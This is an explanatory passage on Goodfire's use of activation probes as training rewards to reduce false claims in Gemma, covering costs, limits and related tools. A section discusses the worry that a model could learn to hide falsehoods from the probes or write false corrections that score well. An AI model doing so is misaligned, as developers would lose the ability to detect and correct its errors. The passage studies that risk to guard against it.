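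Some of the improvement may come from Gemma making fewer claims. With corrections in the text, it made 59.1 checkable claims per answer, down from 63.6, but this 7% drop is too small to account for most of the reduction in false statements. Without the corrections, the trained model made almost as many claims as the original, so the 10% reduction doesn't come from shorter or vaguer answers.

The probes' main advantage is their lower cost. Goodfire estimates that they cost about 90 times less per response than Gemini with web search. The researchers put the cost of the rewards for the first 300 training steps at about $3,800 with the probes, compared with about $344,000 with Gemini. The company's summary gives a lower figure of about $2,500 for the whole training run of some 360 steps. The comparison leaves out the one-time cost of having Gemini label the examples for the probes.

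### Could the model learn to evade the probes?

Critics of this kind of training worry that if a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects a falsehood, the model may learn to represent falsehoods in a way the probe can't detect. The model would still generate falsehoods, but the developer would lose the ability to detect them.

Goodfire runs the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. The probes use the copy's activations during training, so the trained model can't get a higher reward by changing its own activations unless it also writes different text.

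To test whether the probes still worked after training, the researchers ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations and used them to choose among candidate corrections. The shares of successful corrections and withdrawals were almost the same as when the probes ran on the frozen copy. The probe that flags false claims also still worked on the trained model. About 85% of the claims it flagged were false, though it caught only 56% of the false claims.

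Even with a frozen copy, the model could learn to write false corrections that score well on the copy. Goodfire's evidence against this is that Gemini, which checked claims against outside sources using web search, also found fewer false ones after training. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so the probes may have learned its mistakes, and the evaluation would not reveal them. The researchers therefore checked samples by hand.

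Scores on standard tests changed little. The largest drop was on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 69.2% to 67.2%. The experiment is good evidence that a short training run on one medium-sized model didn't ruin the probes. Goodfire's researchers acknowledge that more training could still ruin them, since fooling the probes might eventually become easier for the model than being accurate.

### Detecting a falsehood without explaining it

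Goodfire's probes detect false statements but don't explain why the model made them. A probe might give a 90% chance that a date is wrong, but that doesn't show whether the model confused two people, repeated an error from a web page or guessed because it had learned that guessing is rewarded. Gemma's retractions don't explain the mistakes either, because the reward depends on whether Gemma deals with the false claim, not on whether it gives the true cause.

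The results show that Gemma's activations contain information about its errors that is missing from its answers when it is asked about them. The researchers had Gemma write 256 responses to each flagged claim, then chose the best one using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings. The probes' choice succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. A developer can use this information to reduce errors without knowing how the model computes it.

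ContextCite comes closer to showing that explanations reduce false statements, because identifying the sentences that caused an answer helped a model check it and write a better one. But the method applies only to claims based on documents in the prompt, and the experiments used small models.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant comparison for human readers. Eighteen people had limited time to check long answers from a language model. In one condition they saw only confidence cues. In the other, the software also grouped the doubtful claims, put the most important first, explained why each was doubtful and suggested what to do about it. People checked more efficiently with this help and found the work less demanding. Because the software added several features at once, the explanations may not have caused the improvement. The explanations also gave reasons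 to doubt a claim, such as a suspiciously exact figure, rather than the reason the model had written it. That may be enough for a reader who only wants to avoid repeating a false claim, but a developer who wants to stop the model from making it again needs more.
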